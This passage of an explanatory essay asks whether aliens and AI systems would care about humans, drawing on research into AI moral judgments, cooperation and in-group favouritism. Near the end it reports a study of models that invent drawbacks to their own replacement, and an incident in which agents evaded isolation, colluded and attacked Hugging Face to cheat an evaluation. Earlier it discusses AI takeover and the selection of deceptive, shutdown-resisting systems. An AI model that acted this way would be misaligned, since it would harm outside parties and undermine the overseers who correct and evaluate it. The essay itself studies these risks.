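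Baum and colleagues also imagine aliens that value civilisations and destroy humanity to protect other civilisations from its expansion. Such aliens would have reason to act before people spread to other planets. They might notice the danger by observing changes in Earth's atmosphere. Turchin offers a milder version, in which aliens appalled by how people treat the planet cut the human population to 500 million. Some people have argued that ecosystems would be better off with far fewer humans, or none.

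| Aliens | When they would probably leave people alone | When they might harm people |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Earth has nothing they need | they would gain from it and don't fear the consequences |
| Universalist maximisers | people don't reduce the total they value | they could produce more without people |
| Universalists with a rule against harming | in most circumstances | they don't think the rule covers humans |
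| Obligate xenophobes | they don't know people exist | they find out |

Baum and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of their scenarios is, and they caution that a long list of harmful ones doesn't make harm likely.

### The aliens who broke a treaty

In *Alien Axiology*, technologically superior aliens promise not to harm humanity, then invade and kill billions. They explain that humans have a history of opportunistic violence and would one day have exterminated them. Extinction would have prevented them from honouring thousands of future contracts with other species, so they broke one contract to keep the rest. The human survivors reply that honouring a contract means keeping it even when breaking it seems likely to have better results.

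The aliens count kept promises rather than welfare, though the essay calls them utilitarian. They accept one wrong to prevent many, as a utilitarian might. But an impartial utilitarian would also have to count the billions of dead and the loss of trust, and would need good evidence of the danger. The humans in the story pose no actual threat.

The author's main reply is that a species that abuses its power over a weaker one invites a stronger species to do the same to it. In an infinite universe there will always be a stronger species, so the author thinks every species should show restraint. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) develops the related idea that if people found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more they hadn't seen, and something might be keeping all of them from attacking. As Dam notes, the paper doesn't settle what that would be.

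Fear of stronger parties restrains an aggressor only if a stronger party exists, finds out about the abuse and responds with a punishment it wouldn't otherwise have inflicted. If the chances of these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the abuse adds a 1 per cent risk of punishment. An aggressor concerned only with expected gains would then hold back if the punishment would harm it more than 100 times as much as the abuse would benefit it, as the destruction of its whole civilisation might well do.

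The reply fails if the aggressor is the strongest civilisation within reach, even in an infinite universe, because distant civilisations may never hear what happened. It also fails if a stronger civilisation doesn't care how others treat the weak, was going to attack anyway, or accepts the aliens' calculation and approves. When the reply works, it makes the aggressor cautious only until it is sure that nobody is watching.

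*Alien Axiology* also claims, more hopefully, that intelligent species tend to cooperate even with other species. Its examples include dolphins that play with people. The essay sets aside the many species that humans have driven to extinction, because most of that harm was unintentional. But aliens could also destroy humanity without meaning to.

### A species like a colony

These arguments mostly assume that aliens are individuals with different interests. Some might be more like an ant colony, with members who want nearly the same things. If the members were genetically identical, relatedness would be 1, and under Hamilton's rule natural selection would favour any sacrifice that helped another member reproduce more than it reduced the reproduction of the member making it. Members could routinely sacrifice one to save two, and the one sacrificed might agree.

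Such a species would have little use for promises or individual rights, which protect people from others who want something different. It might also have had little practice at understanding minds that disagree. If it regarded humans as outsiders, it might treat them as ants treat ants from another colony. If it accepted them as members, it might sacrifice them as readily as its own and not understand why they objected.

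Selective breeding could have a similar result. Barkow describes an ancient species that lets only conformists breed and neuters or kills the rest. Eventually its members would find misbehaviour unthinkable and need no police. How they treated humans would depend on what their culture taught about outsiders. A cruel teaching could last a very long time because such a society would change slowly.

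Contact with aliens would have a more extreme outcome if they all thought alike, because none of them would break a promise of peace or object to killing humans. Baum and colleagues point out that aliens might instead be as divided as humans, so that a change of leaders could transform an encounter.

Whether the colony had neighbours would also matter. A single colony that spread over its whole planet might never have met another mind with interests of its own. If there were many colonies, each would have had to deal with outsiders from the beginning. Rival supercolonies of Argentine ants fight along their borders, but intelligent colonies could also bargain and choose which neighbours to trust. Partner choice could then favour trustworthy colonies, as it may have favoured trustworthy people. However, a colony that had learned to treat its neighbours well might still do so only for those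 it needed.

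## What could be expected of artificial minds?

Artificial minds could become very good at dealing with others without caring about any of them, because they lack most of what led animals to care. An AI system has no siblings, no helpless young to raise and usually no partner it will depend on for years. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately try to make a system kind, but they have to do it by other means.

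Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, so it learns how people comfort one another and how they cheat and bully. Developers then use feedback training, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Li and Shirado (2025) suggest in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that this training explains why some models readily cooperate in economic games.

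Feedback training resembles partner choice, because people select the behaviour they like. It also has the same weakness, because a model can earn a high rating by seeming kind, whether or not it cares about the person rating it.

Repeated interaction is a less certain influence. A chatbot may talk to someone once and remember nothing, so it has little to gain from that person's future goodwill. But developers increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks, often with other agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that rewarding agents for collaborating could make them favour one another. It adds that developers publish far more about how models should treat users than about how they should treat other AI agents.

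### Would competition select for selfish systems?

Even if developers build a caring system, competition could replace it with a less caring one. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and armed forces will copy the most competitive systems and abandon the rest. Natural selection requires only variation, copying and differences in success, so it can act on software.

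He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second may seldom break the law, but it has more options, so on average it will do better. By similar reasoning, agents that deceive people, acquire power and resist being switched off have an advantage.

This could happen quickly. Suppose 1 per cent of systems follow the weaker rule, and each leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than a system that follows the stricter one. They would become the majority after 49 generations. That would take about 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but about four years if developers released a new generation every month.

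Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it pursues its own interests with little regard for humans. Such systems might still cooperate with one another. He doubts that the mechanisms that made people altruistic will work between AI systems and humans. However, he calls his scenario speculative and thinks well-designed motives, constraints and institutions could prevent it.

Selection need not always favour ruthless systems. Customers can refuse to use a system that cheats them, just as people avoid untrustworthy friends, and developers can select for gentleness, as Belyaev did with his foxes. But both kinds of selection work only if people can detect deception. Customers also care most about how a system treats them. A system that served its owner loyally and ruined the owner's competitors might sell well, so customers' choices could favour systems that maximise benefits for their own group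 over systems that care about everyone impartially.

### Could an AI keep a little kindness?

If AI systems became much more powerful than people, our survival could depend on whether they cared about us even a little. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued about whether such systems would care at all. Christiano has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, but he objects to the confident claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for a trivial gain.

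Christiano's main evidence is that people care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying those wants. AI systems learn from text written by people who have this kindness, and training rewards them for being kind to users. He therefore sees no good reason to expect AI systems to be a million times less kind than humans.

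Soares replies that an AI could care about the preferences of weaker beings in many ways, most of which wouldn't give people a good future. For example, it might grant wishes that only the most careful people would survive. He doubts that even humans have the simple kindness Christiano describes. He thinks that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would rather teach it about friendship than give it whatever it wanted. Likewise, instead of helping people, an AI might spend the resources on something similar that it liked better.

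How much a little care would achieve also depends on the AI's other goals. Suppose it weights people's welfare at γ = 0.000001, a millionth of the weight it gives its own goal. If the benefits to both grow with the logarithm of resources, the AI does best by giving people a share of

γ ÷ (1 + γ)

or about a millionth of everything it has. But if both benefits grow in direct proportion to resources, it will give people nothing, because each unit counts a million times as much when spent on its own goal. Vallstrom's argument that the very rich can afford to be generous would therefore apply to a super-intelligent AI only if its goals had diminishing returns.

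Competition might remove such weak care, but perhaps only slowly. A system that gave up a millionth of its resources each generation would take about 700,000 generations to fall to half the size of a rival that gave up nothing. This supports Christiano's view that selection against very small amounts of kindness is weak. The danger is greater early on, when Earth might be most of what an AI could use, so leaving it to people would mean giving up much more than a millionth.

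Another objection is that human kindness often doesn't extend to outsiders. People have protected strangers, but they have also committed genocide, and they spend far more on raising animals for food than on protecting them. An AI that had learned to be exactly as kind as humans might treat people the way people treat chickens. Christiano accepts that humans kill cows when doing so serves another goal. An AI with a good use for people's land might likewise kill the people living there.

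### How models answer moral questions

Researchers can't yet test an AI with that much power, but they can ask existing models about harm and impartiality. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. It presented each of the scale's nine statements 60 times, with six versions of the instructions, because models' answers can change with the order of the options.

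Some models contradicted themselves too often to score. Of the 11 that answered consistently about instrumental harm, nine accepted it significantly less than people do. Of the 14 that answered consistently about impartial beneficence, ten endorsed it significantly more. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 1.65 out of 7 for instrumental harm, compared with 3.31 for people, and 5.82 for impartial beneficence, compared with 3.65 for people. Larger models tended to be closer to people on impartial beneficence.

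Most of these models therefore answered like the impartial agent with a rule against harming, not like impartial utilitarians. The scale may have been in their training text, but Marraffini and colleagues found similar results when they tested nine models on 90 new statements. The answers could still reflect what developers trained the models to write.

The answers can also change when models talk to one another. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate how acceptable sacrifices were in moral dilemmas. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the dilemma for six rounds. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

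On the Oxford scale, five of the six models accepted instrumental harm more in pairs than alone. Keshmirian and colleagues also report an overall rise in impartial beneficence, but their figures for individual models show significant falls in three and no clear change in the others. So although discussion made most of the models more tolerant of harm, it may not have made them more concerned about everyone's welfare.

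Human groups also approve of more sacrifices than individuals do, and one study attributes this to greater attention to the consequences. The models showed no single pattern. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more accepting of some choices that utilitarians would reject because they had the worst overall outcome.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning can make a model less generous. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players can keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

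Li and Shirado compared models that answer directly with versions or close relatives that reason at length first. They ran each game 100 times per model, using a single round. These are the shares of trials in which the models cooperated:

| Direct model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
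| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Making GPT-4o reason in 15 steps reduced its cooperation in the public goods game from 96 to 33 per cent. This resembles the earlier model of human cooperation, in which people who stop to think discover when they can profit by defecting.

The reasoning didn't help the group. Over ten rounds, players in all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while those in all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o did. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning can work against social intelligence, but o1's success in the mixed groups suggests that it had and used the competitive form of social intelligence.

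DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated with it, so reasoning isn't the only influence on cooperation. How developers train a model may matter at least as much. A model may also have treated earning points as its task, in which case failing to cooperate doesn't necessarily mean it was unkind.

### Do AI agents favour one another?

Newer models also defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but many cooperate with a partner that resembles them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time in the ordinary game. The researchers then gave each model a score from 0 to 100 per cent for its similarity to its partner.

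Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, switching fully to cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of trials when the score was 80, then fell back to zero at higher scores. With only ten trials at each level, the exact percentages are uncertain.

This looks like helping relatives, but a model can do it without caring about its partner. Suppose the model treats the score s as the probability that its partner will make the same choice, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma that McNally and colleagues used, two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each and a lone cooperator gets 1. Cooperating is then worth

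6s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 5s

and defecting is worth 2, so a model that wants only its own points should cooperate whenever s is above 0.2. The models' written reasoning mostly fits this explanation. It regularly mentioned their own payoffs, and rarely the total for both players. Cooperation of this kind may offer people little protection, because a person will often be less similar to a model than another copy of it is.

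In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured favouritism more directly by having AI agents allocate points that they could not receive themselves. The researchers divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups, and each agent chose among 13 ways to split points between two others. The agents favoured their own group, but the favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human.

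Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly. They also report that the favouritism can return when agents aren't sure whether they are dealing with people. If so, the norm protects only those an agent recognises as human.

There is also evidence of favouritism in models' opinions and judgments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that models were more likely to agree with a majority from their own group, even when only a label such as Blue or Green defined the group. The effect was strongest with fellow AIs, but it was weaker than in humans, and reasoning reduced it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models rated their own writing more favourably than other models' and Claude models favoured their developer, Anthropic. Agreeing with a group or preferring its writing is not the same as caring about its members.

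Models don't always favour other AIs. *PowerBench* (2026) found that they were more likely to refuse a request from an AI agent than the same request from a human, especially if granting it would shift power. Developers' warnings about giving AI too much power may have influenced this. If so, the refusals would be weak evidence of whom the models care about.

### Why answers may not predict conduct

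A model's answer to a dilemma may be a poor guide to what it will do. Trolley problems are common in models' training text, and feedback training can teach a model which answers people approve of. But a real task may not present the decision as a moral one, and the model also has a goal to pursue, perhaps alongside other agents that request its help.

Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for inconsistent choices instead of asking about motives. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios about replacing one AI system with another. Each model judged the same upgrade twice, once in the role of the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. Most scored above 40 per cent on the resulting measure of self-preservation. They invented drawbacks to switching when they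 were the system in use, but dismissed such drawbacks when they were the successor. The decisions were imaginary, but comparing them can reveal a bias that a model trained to deny any wish to preserve itself could hide if asked directly.

Agents have also acted against their own stated judgment outside such tests. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate during an evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents recognised the attack was unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the evaluation, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents had also risked failing their own tasks to help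 the group.

The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without protecting outsiders. It is weaker evidence of loyalty. The inclination to help peers and the risks some agents took might reflect a positive α, the weight an agent puts on other members' welfare. But the agents shared a goal, and many could expect to benefit if the group found a way to cheat, so even agents that cared only about completing their own tasks would have had a reason to join.
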